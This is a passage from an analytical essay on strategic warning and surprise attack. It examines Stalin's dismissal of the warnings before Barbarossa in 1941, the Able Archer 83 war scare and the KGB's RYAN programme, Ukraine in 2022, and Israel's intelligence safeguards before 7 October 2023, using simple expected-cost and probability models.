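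According to Jervis, both sides believed that whoever moved first could advance far enough to disrupt the other's mobilization, and each knew that the other believed this. The navies prepared to defend themselves but did not feel the same pressure to strike, because everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal forts made it foolish to attack a fleet in harbour. The belief about armies was wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage. Jervis thinks that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

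Historians have raised two main objections. The first is that some leaders wanted a war, or were at least willing to risk one. In early July, Germany had promised to support Austria-Hungary, which attacked Serbia before Russia ordered its general mobilization. Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders had been prepared to fight for a dominant position in Europe. The second objection, made by Marc Trachtenberg, is that leaders understood mobilizing would lead to war and didn't stumble into one. He also argues that the German chancellor waited for Russia to mobilize first so that Russia would get the blame.

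Jervis replies that asking whether Germany acted from ambition or fear is partly misleading, because its leaders thought war was the best way both to expand and to avoid decline. But these objections still weaken 1914 as an example. Russia's mobilization probably hastened a general war and helped to widen a local one, but it didn't turn a peaceful neighbour into an attacker. Germany's mobilization was also an unusual precaution, because its plan required troops to enter neutral countries almost at once.

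### The warnings of 1941

Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, wrote in his memoirs that he and the defence minister asked Stalin in mid-June 1941 to put the troops near the border on alert. Stalin replied that this would mean war. The Soviet Union had signed a non-aggression pact with Germany in August 1939, but on 18 December 1940 Hitler had ordered his armed forces to prepare an invasion, Operation Barbarossa.

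Barton Whaley, who studied deception in war, listed 84 warnings that probably reached Soviet intelligence, according to *Codeword Barbarossa*, Stine's (1974) review of his book. *What Stalin Knew* (Steury, 2006) cites 87. In December 1940 Rudolf von Scheliha, a German diplomat who spied for the Soviet Union, reported that Hitler planned to declare war the following March, according to another review with the same title.

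In a message reproduced by Weapons and Warfare, Winston Churchill told Stalin in April that the Germans had begun moving three armoured divisions from Romania to southern Poland when they thought Yugoslavia was safely on their side, and had cancelled the move after a coup in Belgrade. Churchill attributed this to a trusted agent to hide that Britain was reading German signals. Stalin therefore couldn't check the source, and he knew that Britain would benefit if he went to war with Germany.

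The historian Kirill Anderson says in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion* that the warnings named different dates. Scheliha's date in March was wrong, since Hitler had told his forces to be ready by 15 May. Informants who named mid-May were closer. Like Oster in 1939, they had reported a real plan that Hitler then postponed. He invaded Yugoslavia and Greece in April and later set the attack for 22 June.

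Predicted invasion dates that passed without an attack added to Stalin's doubts, but he had an earlier reason to distrust the warnings. On 20 March Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, had already told him that reports of a war that spring were disinformation from British or perhaps German intelligence.

### The ultimatum that never came

Stalin believed that Germany would make demands before it attacked. Germany couldn't hide its troops, so it spread the story that they were meant to extort concessions. According to Weapons and Warfare, Soviet intelligence then reported both a coming war and a coming ultimatum. If an ultimatum was coming, war might not be, because Stalin could negotiate. He also thought Hitler wouldn't risk a war on two fronts. The New York Sun's *Stalin's Bad Days* reports that he insisted Hitler would conquer England first.

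This view wasn't absurd, since British intelligence also saw the German build-up as a way of putting pressure on Moscow before negotiations, and only fully recognized how likely war was at the end of May. Gabriel Gorodetsky makes this point in *Roundtable XX-30*, a debate among historians (Pons, Gorodetsky and colleagues, 2019). Stalin also suspected that Britain wanted to draw him into the war or make a separate peace with Germany. In May Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy in the Nazi party, flew to Britain on a peace mission of his own. British intelligence used his arrival to keep Moscow guessing about whether talks were under way, which made Stalin more suspicious of British warnings.

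German troops on the border could mean either an ultimatum or an attack, so the arrival of more troops couldn't show which was coming. The absence of any demand was better evidence. Suppose Stalin thought in the spring that an ultimatum was 80 per cent likely and an attack without one 20 per cent likely. If Germany meant to send an ultimatum, it had perhaps an 80 per cent chance of doing so by mid-June, because it needed the summer for fighting. When no demand had arrived by then, Stalin should have raised his estimate of the chance of an attack without an ultimatum to about 56 per cent.

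### The last week

On 14 June the official Soviet news agency, TASS, published a statement that dismissed rumours of war and linked them to the British ambassador, Stafford Cripps. TASS said that Germany had made no demands and was keeping to the pact, and that the summer call-up of Soviet reservists was only for training. Stalin may have hoped that Germany would respond with a denial or a demand, but it issued neither.

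Three days later Stalin received a report from an informant in the German air ministry that preparations for an attack were complete. He wrote an obscenity on it and called the man a "disinformer". Steury writes that Soviet forces let German aircraft fly reconnaissance missions deep into Soviet territory and German soldiers cross the border to gather intelligence. Soviet trains were still delivering grain and raw materials to Germany on the last night before the invasion.

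On 21 June a German soldier, Alfred Liskov, deserted and said the attack would begin within hours, according to BooksDirect's *Codeword Barbarossa*. At about half past midnight Moscow warned the border districts of a possible surprise attack on 22 or 23 June. It ordered troops not to yield to "provocative actions", but also to be fully ready for combat. Before dawn they were to occupy the border fortifications secretly, and disperse and camouflage their aircraft.

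The attack began less than three hours later, before many units had seen the order. According to *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, German troops captured some Soviet soldiers in their barracks and took every bridge on the border rivers from the Baltic to the Carpathians. Stalin at first thought rogue German generals were trying to provoke him, and he wanted to hear from Berlin before ordering a counterattack, according to Warfare History Network. Even when he ordered the army to destroy the invaders, he told ground troops not to cross the border.

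### Why restraint gained nothing

By June 1941 Hitler had decided to invade and set a date, so Soviet restraint couldn't prevent the invasion. His generals weren't worried about a Soviet attack either. Franz Halder, head of the German army's general staff, said when explaining the reasons for the invasion that the Germans couldn't expect the Russians "to do us the favor of attacking". In 1942 Hitler told the Finnish commander that he would have invaded even if he had known how many tanks the Soviet Union had, which suggests that a show of readiness might not have deterred him. But preparing could still have saved many Soviet aircraft and soldiers.

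Stalin's fear had been more reasonable the year before. In November 1940 his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, went to Berlin with demanding terms for joining Germany's alliance with Italy and Japan. Cynthia Roberts, who took part in the debate with Gorodetsky, writes that this strengthened Hitler's resolve to destroy the Soviet Union. Hitler had been considering an invasion since the summer, but he hadn't yet signed the December order, and Soviet actions could still affect what he did. Stalin kept acting as if they could even after that was no longer true.

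Stalin also had reason to hold back because his army was still recovering from his purges and its poor performance against Finland, and he hoped to postpone a war until the army was stronger. That would have justified considerable restraint if Hitler's timetable had depended on Soviet behaviour, but Hitler had delayed the attack for other reasons.

### Deception, strategy or self-deception

Whaley thinks German deception explains the surprise. Unlike Wohlstetter, who thought noise had hidden the signals before Pearl Harbor, he argues that the Germans gave Stalin a clear but false explanation of what he saw. They first presented the troops near the Soviet border as part of preparations to invade Britain. According to Ziemke's *Stalin Deceived*, in February the Germans added two deception operations, Shark and Harpoon, which simulated preparations for landings from France and Norway.

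Gorodetsky thinks Stalin had a rational strategy that failed. In his account, Stalin wanted to stay out of the war, expected a peace conference, and tried to appease Hitler because he thought he could still negotiate. Once subordinates knew the policy, they stopped assessing the intelligence independently. Haslam (2000) objects in *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941* that a level-headed leader wouldn't have wiped out two-thirds of his officer corps while Hitler was trying to dominate Europe. Stalin had also removed so many spies that Moscow had no contact with its agents in London throughout 1940.

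David Murphy, a former CIA officer, puts most of the blame on Stalin's self-deception. According to a HistoryNet review (2006), he argues that Soviet intelligence gave Stalin accurate warnings, but Stalin accepted German deception and refused to believe Western governments. Murphy also reprints two letters, of uncertain authenticity, in which Hitler assured Stalin on his honour that Germany wouldn't attack.

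The fates of the intelligence chiefs support Murphy. Ivan Proskurov, who led military intelligence before Golikov, insisted on telling Stalin the truth and was shot in October 1941. Golikov altered or suppressed reports that contradicted Stalin's views, and prospered. But the thesis *Soviet Intelligence on the Eve of War, 1939-1941* argues that the overall picture was muddled and easy to discount. Steury mostly agrees with Murphy but thinks Murphy counts too many things as warnings, including Hitler's visit to two battleships in May.

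British analysts had no reason to appease Hitler and didn't work for a leader who shot people for bringing bad news, yet like Stalin they expected negotiations until late May. German deception and ambiguous evidence are therefore enough to explain much of Stalin's error in the spring, but not why he held to his view for another three weeks after the British had largely abandoned theirs. His need to believe that appeasement was working and his subordinates' fear of contradicting him explain that better.

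### How the best choice changes

Suppose a country loses 100 in an attack if it is unprepared and 40 if it has openly mobilized. An undecided adversary has a 10 per cent chance of attacking, which rises to 30 per cent if he sees a mobilization. An adversary who has already decided to attack will do so regardless of what he sees. Mobilizing costs 2. Quiet precautions cost 1, don't alarm the adversary, and reduce the loss from an attack to 60.

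| Expected cost | Adversary undecided | Adversary decided |
|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 10 | 100 |
| Quiet precautions | 7 | 61 |
| Open mobilization | 14 | 42 |

Mobilizing openly is worse than doing nothing if the adversary is undecided, but much better if he has already decided to attack. If the country had only these two options, it should mobilize whenever it thought the chance that he had decided was more than about 6.5 per cent, even though mobilizing triples the danger from an undecided adversary.

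Quiet precautions are better than doing nothing in both cases, and better than open mobilization when the chance that the adversary has decided to attack is below about 27 per cent.

The table is based on the assumption that mobilization frightens an undecided adversary, but it may deter him instead. If it halved his chance of attacking, to 5 per cent, the expected loss from mobilizing would be only 4, and mobilizing would be the best choice in both columns. Anyone who argues that a precaution would provoke an attack therefore has to explain why it would frighten this adversary more than it would discourage him.

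### Ukraine in the winter of 2021–22

In March and April 2021 Russia massed about 100,000 troops near Ukraine. It called this an exercise and announced on 22 April that the troops would go home, but it left much of their heavy equipment in place. President Joe Biden had offered Vladimir Putin a summit, which made it easy to see the build-up as a bid for concessions. Russia massed troops again in the autumn. By early December American officials were telling reporters that Russia could attack early in 2022 with as many as 175,000 troops.

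On 28 January President Volodymyr Zelensky told foreign journalists that he didn't see a greater threat than during the build-up of the previous spring. He said talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging the economy. His comparison with an earlier alarm is more direct evidence of a cry-wolf effect than anything Israel's leaders are known to have said on the morning of 6 October 1973. But he also wanted to calm the public, so he may have been more worried than he sounded.

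Zelensky told The Washington Post that August that warning the public the previous autumn would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month, and that people would have fled, making the country easier to conquer. This concern differs from Stalin's fear of provocation, because panic does harm even when there is no danger of provoking the adversary. Governments can also take precautions other than a public warning.

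American reports gave 16 February as a possible date for the invasion, but no attack came that day. On the 18th Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to attack. Ukraine began calling up reservists only in the last two days before Russia invaded on the 24th.

Ukrainian commanders had also taken quieter steps. In the last days and hours before the invasion, they moved many aircraft and air-defence batteries, and Russian missiles then hit some positions that the Ukrainians had already left. In the south, where few troops guarded the routes out of Crimea, Russia captured the city of Kherson in about a week. An earlier call-up might have helped there. It could also have given Putin a pretext, but he didn't need it, because he claimed that Ukraine was committing genocide.

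### Which precautions are likely to provoke

An adversary has most to fear from precautions that would also help an attack on him. Before the United States entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the stern, so they could defend themselves but not start a fight. Most weapons are harder to classify as defensive or offensive. Jervis suggests asking whether a measure can keep an enemy out without helping troops enter the enemy's territory, as fixed fortifications and warning systems can.

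| | Could help an attack | Little use in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | Calling up reserves, or moving tanks to the border | Digging trenches, laying mines and blocking roads |
| Hard to see | Moving assault troops at night, or secretly fuelling bombers | Bringing ammunition to anti-aircraft guns, or dispersing aircraft away from the border |

Secretly preparing forces that could attack is the most dangerous choice if the adversary finds out, because the secrecy looks suspicious. Hidden defensive measures are much safer, but they can't deter an adversary who doesn't know about them. A government can start with hidden measures and add trenches and minefields when it wants the adversary to see that an attack would bring heavy losses.

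The context can still change how threatening a measure looks. The anti-aircraft missiles that protected Egypt's army in 1973 also allowed it to cross the Suez Canal. Jervis quotes the German foreign minister as saying in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, France could no longer enter and the countries of central Europe would reconsider their foreign policies. Civilian shelters can look like preparation for a nuclear first strike, and they were one of the signs Soviet intelligence watched for before 1983. A third country may also blame whoever acts first, as Israel's leaders feared when they refused to strike first in October 1973.

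Stalin did nearly the opposite of what these distinctions imply he should have done. He kept large forces close to the border, in positions that Steury thinks made little sense for defence. Viktor Suvorov, a former Soviet officer, later used this deployment to argue that Stalin had planned to attack first. Gorodetsky rejects that argument and describes the deployment as a show of force. Yet Stalin waited until the last night before the German attack to order troops to occupy the border fortifications, a step that would have threatened Germany much less.

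## Reading too much into warning signs: Able Archer 83

The generals who commanded Soviet forces in the early 1980s were young men when Germany launched its surprise attack on their country in 1941. Miles traces their preoccupation with surprise attack partly to that memory in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. Soviet intelligence began a long search for signs of an American nuclear strike. By one account, it came close to mistaking a Western exercise for a real attack in November 1983.

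*Over-reading* means treating ambiguous or harmless events as proof that an enemy is preparing to attack. The opposite error is dismissal, which means explaining away signs of a real attack. A warning that doesn't come true counts as over-reading only if the person who gave it thought the evidence was stronger than it was.

Lowering the action threshold makes this error more likely. A government that acts on a 1 per cent chance of attack has to collect weak signs, and most weak signs have harmless causes, so most of its alarms will be false. Officials can still judge the threat soundly if they remember how weak the signs were. But a report can lose its caveats on the way up, and a minister who has paid for a precaution has a reason to believe the threat was real. The adversary may also notice the precaution and take some of his own, which then look like further signs of an attack.

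### Operation RYAN

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, told a KGB conference that the new American administration was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. The speech appears in *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990). According to Fischer's *A Cold War Conundrum*, the Soviet intelligence services went on alert in 1981 and began a new programme to collect warning signs. Its name, RYAN, comes from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

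Miles describes the kinds of sign the KGB and its allies planned to watch for, drawing on an East German document of 1984.

| Kind of sign | Examples |
|---|---|
| Political and military | Full car parks at government buildings, officials abruptly leaving dinners, troops receiving protective suits |
| Intelligence | More Western agents entering Warsaw Pact countries, Western embassies destroying documents |
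| Civil defence | Large blood drives, spot checks on fallout shelters, museums closing to move their collections |
| Economic | Large transfers of assets to banks in neutral countries, mass slaughter of livestock |

The KGB also wanted reports on the movement of expensive jewellery and rare paintings. Most of these signs would probably appear before a planned nuclear war, but some can also have ordinary causes, such as a hospital blood shortage or a late-night budget negotiation.

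In February 1983 the KGB ordered its London station, and others in NATO countries, to report on the signs every two weeks. None of the London officers who did political reporting for RYAN believed an attack was near, according to the Advisory Board. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was wrong. They thought their station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that stations had to report alarming information even when they doubted it.

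An officer who did this honestly could still mislead Moscow. Suppose a list has 20 independent signs, and each appears in 80 per cent of fortnights when an enemy is preparing an attack and in 20 per cent of ordinary ones. In an ordinary fortnight the officer will find about four. Each is four times as likely if an attack is coming, so the four together are 256 times as likely. If his superiors had put the chance of an attack at one in 1,000 and heard only about those four signs, they would raise it to about 20 per cent. But each of the 16 missing signs is four times as likely to be absent if no attack is coming, which makes the full set of findings nearly 17 million times as likely in an ordinary fortnight. Real signs aren't independent, so the true figures would be far less extreme, but leaving out the missing signs would still raise the estimate when it should fall.

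A longer list makes this worse. Erich Mielke, the East German security minister, complained in 1983 that the draft list was too narrow, and the final version of 1986 had 292 items. If each item had only a 5 per cent chance of turning up in a quiet fortnight, officers would find about 15 on average.

The KGB required stations to report even when they had found nothing new, which could have corrected the mistake. A form that made officers mark every sign as present or absent would have corrected it. A general report is much less useful when the station knows headquarters wants alarming news.

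### The computer behind the programme

RYAN also included a computer model that compared Soviet and American power. The Advisory Board reports that the KGB put it into use in 1979, that it held 40,000 weighted items of data, and that about 200 employees kept it up to date. The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

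Such a score could at most show that the United States had an opportunity to attack, not that anyone in Washington wanted to. The Board admitted that it didn't know how much the model influenced Soviet leaders, and it found no sign that they had tied the model to any military plan.

Miles gives a very different account, in which RYAN was still a research project in November 1983. The KGB housed it in a research institute, and a month before the exercise the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the central decisions had not yet been made. Many officials distrusted the computers. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, pointed out that American systems had often reported flocks of geese or forest fires as Soviet attacks. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign spies, called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time".

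The two accounts conflict more over the computer than over the collection of signs. Officers in London were clearly sending reports in 1983, even if the system for analysing them wasn't ready. Alarming reports could therefore have reached Moscow, but probably no one there would have decided on war because of a RYAN calculation.

### What was new in the exercise

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO staffs practised the procedures for ordering the use of nuclear weapons. In 1983 it came at the end of a larger series called Autumn Forge. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) retells the scenario, in which a war in Yemen drew in the superpowers and the Soviet Union took Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. Soviet troops then invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually replied with nuclear strikes.

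The exercise was only partly routine. Chronologies published by the National Security Archive (2013), a private group that obtains secret government documents, show at least four components that earlier exercises lacked. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) lists the features that might have alarmed an observer. Earlier in the autumn, 170 flights had carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. During Able Archer, commanders moved from their permanent war headquarters to an alternate one and tried out new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some participants mistakenly called bomber flights "strikes". Aircraft also taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

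The White House kept President Ronald Reagan, Vice President George Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise so that Moscow would see it as a rehearsal and not be alarmed.

### What Soviet forces did

The best evidence of an unusual Soviet response comes from a January 1989 memorandum by General Leonard Perroots, who in 1983 was the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe. The 1990 report cited the memorandum, but it remained secret, and the National Security Archive sued for it in 2019, according to Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. The State Department printed it in 2021 in an appendix to a volume of historical documents, and the Archive has reproduced that appendix as *Editorial Note*.

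On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. Each regiment had to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes, which would have meant at least 108 aircraft if the order applied everywhere. One squadron asked to leave off its electronic jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that the squadron was loading weapons it had never carried before, and so was probably arming for war.

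Soviet air units in Poland also went on alert. An American intelligence report of 2 December said that their measures had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The Advisory Board's report, quoted by Jones and colleagues, adds that helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and that Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions. Soviet forces suspended all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat.

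The alert didn't extend to all Soviet forces. Miles reports that some missile bases raised their readiness and held launch drills but never approached the level required for war. Officers there heard that the danger was greater because of the 7 November holiday marking the Bolshevik Revolution, not because of the exercise.

Sources disagree on the exercise's dates. Perroots remembered it starting on 3 November, while Miles dates it to 7–11 November. A letter reprinted in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) uses an American after-action report to reject a third set of dates, 2–11 November. If Miles is right, the Soviet alert began five days before the exercise, so the alert may have been a response to the whole autumn series of exercises or a precaution for the holiday.

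### Perroots's advice

On the morning of 5 November, Perroots saw the report of the alert in East Germany and told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the Soviets were probably reacting to the exercise. Minter asked whether to raise the readiness of real American forces. Perroots replied that they should watch carefully but didn't have enough evidence to justify raising it. Minter left his forces as they were, and several days later the Soviet units returned to normal.

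Perroots didn't know then about the nuclear preparations in Poland or about RYAN. He later learned from Gordievsky's reports that Soviet analysts expected a Western attack to begin from a stage of alert called State Orange, and he realized that NATO had been simulating that stage when Minter asked his question. If real American aircraft had begun arming at that moment, Soviet observers would have seen almost exactly what their analysts had predicted. Each side would then have taken the other's precautions as confirmation of its fears, which is the danger of the security dilemma.

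The Advisory Board thought that Perroots and the other officers had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance". But Perroots wrote that if he had known then what he learned later, he wasn't certain what advice he would have given. More warning might therefore have led to a worse decision, because an officer who knew about the nuclear preparations but not about the Soviet fear behind them would have had a strong case for raising the alert.

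The papers released in 2021 include replies to his memorandum from CIA analysts and the national warning staff. They said it contained nothing to change their view of Soviet intentions, but agreed that commanders in Europe needed quicker assessments from Washington. They had no solution to the paradox that he had made the right judgement for the wrong reasons.

### The case for a real danger

The Advisory Board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. It had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. It was more cautious about how worried Soviet leaders were.

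Its argument rests partly on the economic burden of the Soviet measures. In June 1984 William Casey, the director of the CIA, wrote to Reagan that propaganda alone couldn't easily explain them. Moscow had stopped sending army trucks to help with the harvest, converted tractor factories to make tanks and kept soldiers in service for longer. A government that wanted only to frighten Western voters could have used speeches without disrupting its economy. But the army withheld its trucks in 1984, after Able Archer, so this is better evidence that Moscow feared war in general than that it believed the exercise was cover for an attack.

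The Board also criticized two American intelligence estimates from 1984 that had confidently described the war scare as propaganda. Analysts had reasoned that if Moscow had feared an attack, it would have alerted more than a few air units. The Board objected that the analysts had assumed that units they knew nothing about had not gone on alert. Some intelligence officials thought Moscow might have prepared quietly to be ready for an attack without provoking one.

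The Advisory Board wanted analysts to give the probability of each explanation and the danger of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose analysts had put the chance that the Soviet fear was genuine at only 10 per cent, and had thought that ignoring a genuine fear would add one percentage point to the risk of nuclear war. Toning down an exercise would then be worthwhile if a war would do more than 1,000 times as much harm as the change. That threshold is low, but it applies to a precaution that reassures the other side. Soviet officials could have used the same reasoning to justify watching for an attack, but not striking first, because a pre-emptive strike on a false alarm would itself have started a nuclear war.

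The Board may have read too much into some of its evidence. It acknowledged that some of the Soviet measures had harmless explanations, but chose to treat them all as one pattern. Israeli analysts had failed to add up the signs in 1973. However, the signs of 1983 could have had a common cause other than fear of an imminent attack, such as a Soviet effort to catch up with the American military build-up. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought the main cause was the struggle over the Soviet leadership. Andropov had needed the army's support to take power in 1982, and exaggerating the American threat would have helped him get it. Gordievsky also suspected that the alarm over RYAN was some kind of internal political ploy.

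### The case that leaders weren't afraid

Miles worked largely from the archives of the Soviet Union's allies, which the Board couldn't use. Before the exercise, East German military intelligence knew the script and reported that the move to nuclear war was for training and didn't reflect NATO's view of the world situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote barely more than a page about Able Archer. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, saw no sign that the alliance was preparing for war.

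Soviet leaders also behaved as if nothing much had happened. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had held an emergency meeting in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, but its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, who was a member, later said that the exercise never came up at the Politburo. Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was too ill to attend, but his bodyguards recalled no urgent visits to his bedside.

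Miles also argues that most accounts of a near-war go back to one man, Gordievsky, whose story later books repeated. Gordievsky said he had seen an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. Nobody has found the telegram in the archives. Perroots noted that Gordievsky knew nothing of the Soviet air alert. Gordievsky's story and the air alert are therefore separate pieces of evidence, and neither shows that Soviet leaders ordered the air alert because they expected an attack.

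This is a strong case against the idea that the Politburo was about to order a nuclear strike, but it is weaker about the armed forces. The East German reports that predate the exercise can't show what Soviet air commanders thought once it began. The most important Soviet military and KGB files remain closed, and retired generals had reason to deny that they had panicked. Miles also argues that frightened commanders would hardly have ended the alert on 9 November, the day the exercise turned to nuclear weapons. But if flights were suspended until the 10th, as the Board reported, forces hadn't fully returned to normal by the 9th.

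The State Department's editors wrote in 2021 that the Soviet military had "unquestionably" reacted differently than in previous years, but that its reasons remained unclear. They also thought later assessments had conflated the exercise with the wider talk of war in Moscow. This evidence best fits a limited danger. Soviet air units took serious precautions, their leaders probably didn't expect an attack, and the greatest risk was that Western forces would have responded in kind.

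The National Security Archive's copy of the volume also contains evidence against the popular claim that learning of the Soviet alarm turned Reagan towards diplomacy. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, said in 1988 that Reagan had planned the change for his second term all along, and thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending to be. Reagan did write in his diary on 18 November 1983 that someone ought to tell the Soviets that nobody in Washington meant to attack.

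### Petrov's alarm

Six weeks before the exercise, on 26 September, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, immediately judged it a false alarm. Miles writes that the General Staff in Moscow accepted his decision at once, which would be surprising if its members had expected an American attack. But they may simply have distrusted a new system. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* claims that Petrov didn't inform his superiors, in which case their reaction can't be evidence of what they expected.

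An alarm like Petrov's is easy to test because a real missile attack would have predictable features. To disarm the Soviet Union, an enemy would have had to fire at most Soviet missile silos at once. Ground radars would also have detected the missiles about 13 minutes before they landed, so if the radars detected nothing, the satellites were wrong. RYAN's warning signs, such as full car parks and blood drives, didn't predict an attack on any particular day, so the absence of any one event couldn't rule out an American attack as quickly.

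### Telling 1983 from 1941

Restraint was right for Perroots in November 1983 but disastrous for Stalin in June 1941. A general who knew only one of these cases might conclude that he should never answer an enemy's alert, or that he always should. To decide whether to respond, he needs evidence that would look different in the two situations.

An exercise in nuclear release produces nearly all the messages that a real release would, so hearing them hardly helps an observer tell the two apart. The observer has to look for things that a real attack would require and an exercise would not.

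| | June 1941 | November 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Forces | German troops had massed on the border | NATO had no invasion force in place |
| Informants inside the other side's command | A source in the German air ministry reported that preparations were complete | A source at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war |
| Final orders | A German deserter said the attack would begin within hours | Soviet monitors listening to NATO's nuclear release circuits heard no genuine order |

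The absence of an invasion force was the weakest of these reassurances in 1983, because American long-range missiles could have struck without one. The Pershing 1A missiles that took part in the exercise could fly only 740 kilometres and couldn't have reached Moscow from West Germany. The movements of Western leaders were more informative. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, spent two days of the exercise in Bonn for talks with the West German chancellor. She would probably not have gone there if her allies were about to start a nuclear war from West German soil.

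Western commanders had to judge whether the Soviet alert was a preparation to attack or a fearful response to the exercise. Its narrow extent and its timing both suggested fear. Knowing what Soviet officers had been told to look for under RYAN would have helped much more, but that information didn't circulate among American analysts until October 1985.

As a simpler step, Perroots suggested that NATO hold the exercise at a different time of year, when an unusual halt in Soviet flights would be easier to see. The Soviet air force normally stopped flying for the holiday on 7 November, so for days American analysts didn't notice that its aircraft were staying on the ground for another reason.

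## Safeguards against dismissed warnings, and the test of 7 October 2023

Perroots gave good advice in November 1983 partly by instinct, and a government can't count on having such an officer on duty. Many governments have tried to protect themselves with rules and institutions instead. Each safeguard works only against a particular failure. A devil's advocate, for example, can challenge an assumption but can't make a mobilization cheaper.

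| Failure | Safeguard | How it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed assumption | Devil's advocate | Someone has the job of arguing against the main estimate |
| Fixed assumption | Several independent estimates | One agency's mistake doesn't become everyone's |
| Fixed assumption | Analysis of competing hypotheses | Analysts look for evidence that an explanation can't account for |
| Fixed assumption | Observations named in advance | Analysts agree beforehand on what would change their minds |
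| Cry-wolf effect | Stated probabilities | A quiet outcome doesn't discredit someone who said "20 per cent" |
| Cry-wolf effect | Scored records | Leaders judge a source on all its forecasts, not just the last one |
| Cry-wolf effect | Review after each alarm | Officials separate false alarms from averted and postponed attacks |
| Expensive response | Graded measures | Leaders can act on weak evidence at low cost |

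To analyse competing hypotheses, analysts list every explanation they can think of and compare each piece of evidence with all of them. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well can't help them choose, however alarming or reassuring it seems.

A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if an attack comes and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives an attack a 10 per cent chance scores 0.01 if none comes and 0.81 if one does. Over 100 alarms, of which ten are real, an analyst who always says 10 per cent totals 9, and a colleague who dismisses every alarm, giving each a 0 per cent chance, totals 10. But if only one alarm in 100 is real, an analyst who correctly says 1 per cent each time totals 0.99 and the colleague totals 1. Such scores barely distinguish good judgement from automatic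 dismissal when attacks are very rare, so a government should also estimate the expense and harm that would have resulted from following each analyst's advice.

### What a cheaper response is worth

Suppose full mobilization costs 10 and would prevent the whole of a loss of 100. It is worthwhile when the chance of attack is above 10 per cent. A partial measure, such as recalling officers from leave and having border units stand guard at dawn, costs 1 and prevents half the loss. It is worthwhile when the chance is above

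1 / (0.5 × 100) = 2 per cent.

The partial measure costs a tenth as much as full mobilization and is worth taking at a fifth of the probability needed to justify full mobilization. If 20 alarms in a row prove false, responding with the partial measure costs 20 units instead of 200, which gives leaders less reason to resent whoever raised the alarms.

A government that has this option should also wait longer before mobilizing fully. Full mobilization costs 9 more than the partial measure and prevents another half of the loss, so it is the better choice only when the chance of attack is above 18 per cent.

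These figures hold only if the measure suits the attack. If soldiers guard the wrong place and prevent only 2 per cent of the loss, the same measure is worthwhile only when the probability of an attack is above 50 per cent. General Short's sabotage alert in Hawaii required few resources, but it did nothing to stop an air attack.

### What Israel changed after 1973

The Agranat Commission had criticized the government for relying on estimates from military intelligence alone. In 1974, according to Al Majalla, military intelligence set up a department, known in Israel as the devil's-advocate unit, to check and contradict the work of its other branches. The government also let the Mossad and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, do more analysis of their own. Shmuel Bar, a former Israeli intelligence officer, writes in *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”* (2025) that the agencies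 then competed to challenge each other's assumptions, partly to get leaders' attention. He thinks the competition improved their estimates.

Another reform gave regional commands and border divisions their own analysts and the authority to raise an alarm. In 1973 Northern Command's intelligence officer expected an attack, but his view never reached the government. The journalist Itay Ilnai (2024), in *'The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7'*, explains that the army wanted officers close to the enemy to contradict headquarters when they saw something different.

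Israel later weakened some of these safeguards. The devil's-advocate unit shrank to a handful of people, according to The Cipher Brief's *One year later lessons from Israel's October 7 intelligence failures*. In 2012 the government left the Shin Bet as the only agency running informants in Gaza, to avoid duplicate work between agencies, The Jerusalem Post reports. In 2018 Southern Command, which was responsible for the Gaza border, took intelligence gathering away from its department for warning signs. Some officers objected that duplication is useful in this kind of work.

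### The belief that Hamas was deterred

On the morning of 7 October 2023, thousands of attackers led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, broke into southern Israel. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. The Israeli army published its main inquiries in February 2025, and the Shin Bet published a summary of its own a week later.

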